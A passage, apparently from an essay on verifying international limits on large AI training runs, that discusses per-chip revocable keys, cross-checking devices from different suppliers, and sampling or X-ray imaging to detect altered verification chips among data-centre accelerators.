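The better reply is to design the system so that it doesn't depend on any single chip. Each chip can have its own revocable key, so a stolen key exposes only one device. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an inspecting side could run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, which would reveal a backdoor unless the suppliers had coordinated. Pairing a chip from each side in the same server extends this idea and makes a false statement harder to produce, but either chip could leak the operator's secrets.

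The large scale of the forbidden activity also makes cheating easier to detect. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Suppose a hidden training run needs 10,000 accelerators, each with its own verification chip. The cheater then has to get 10,000 altered chips into a stock of 10 million, which is the 0.1% row of the table. If there is instead one verification chip per server of eight accelerators, the cheater needs 1,250 altered chips out of 1.25 million, also 0.1%. Either way, 3,743 scans would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, and 373 scans would give a 26% chance.

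Sampling is less suited to chips on external links, because even a single tap can matter and a sample could miss it. Full imaging suits these chips better. The example has only 20,000 of them, few enough to image every one if they use an old process and survive the X-ray dose. Sampling is more useful for the large stocks inside data centres, where a cheater needs many altered chips.
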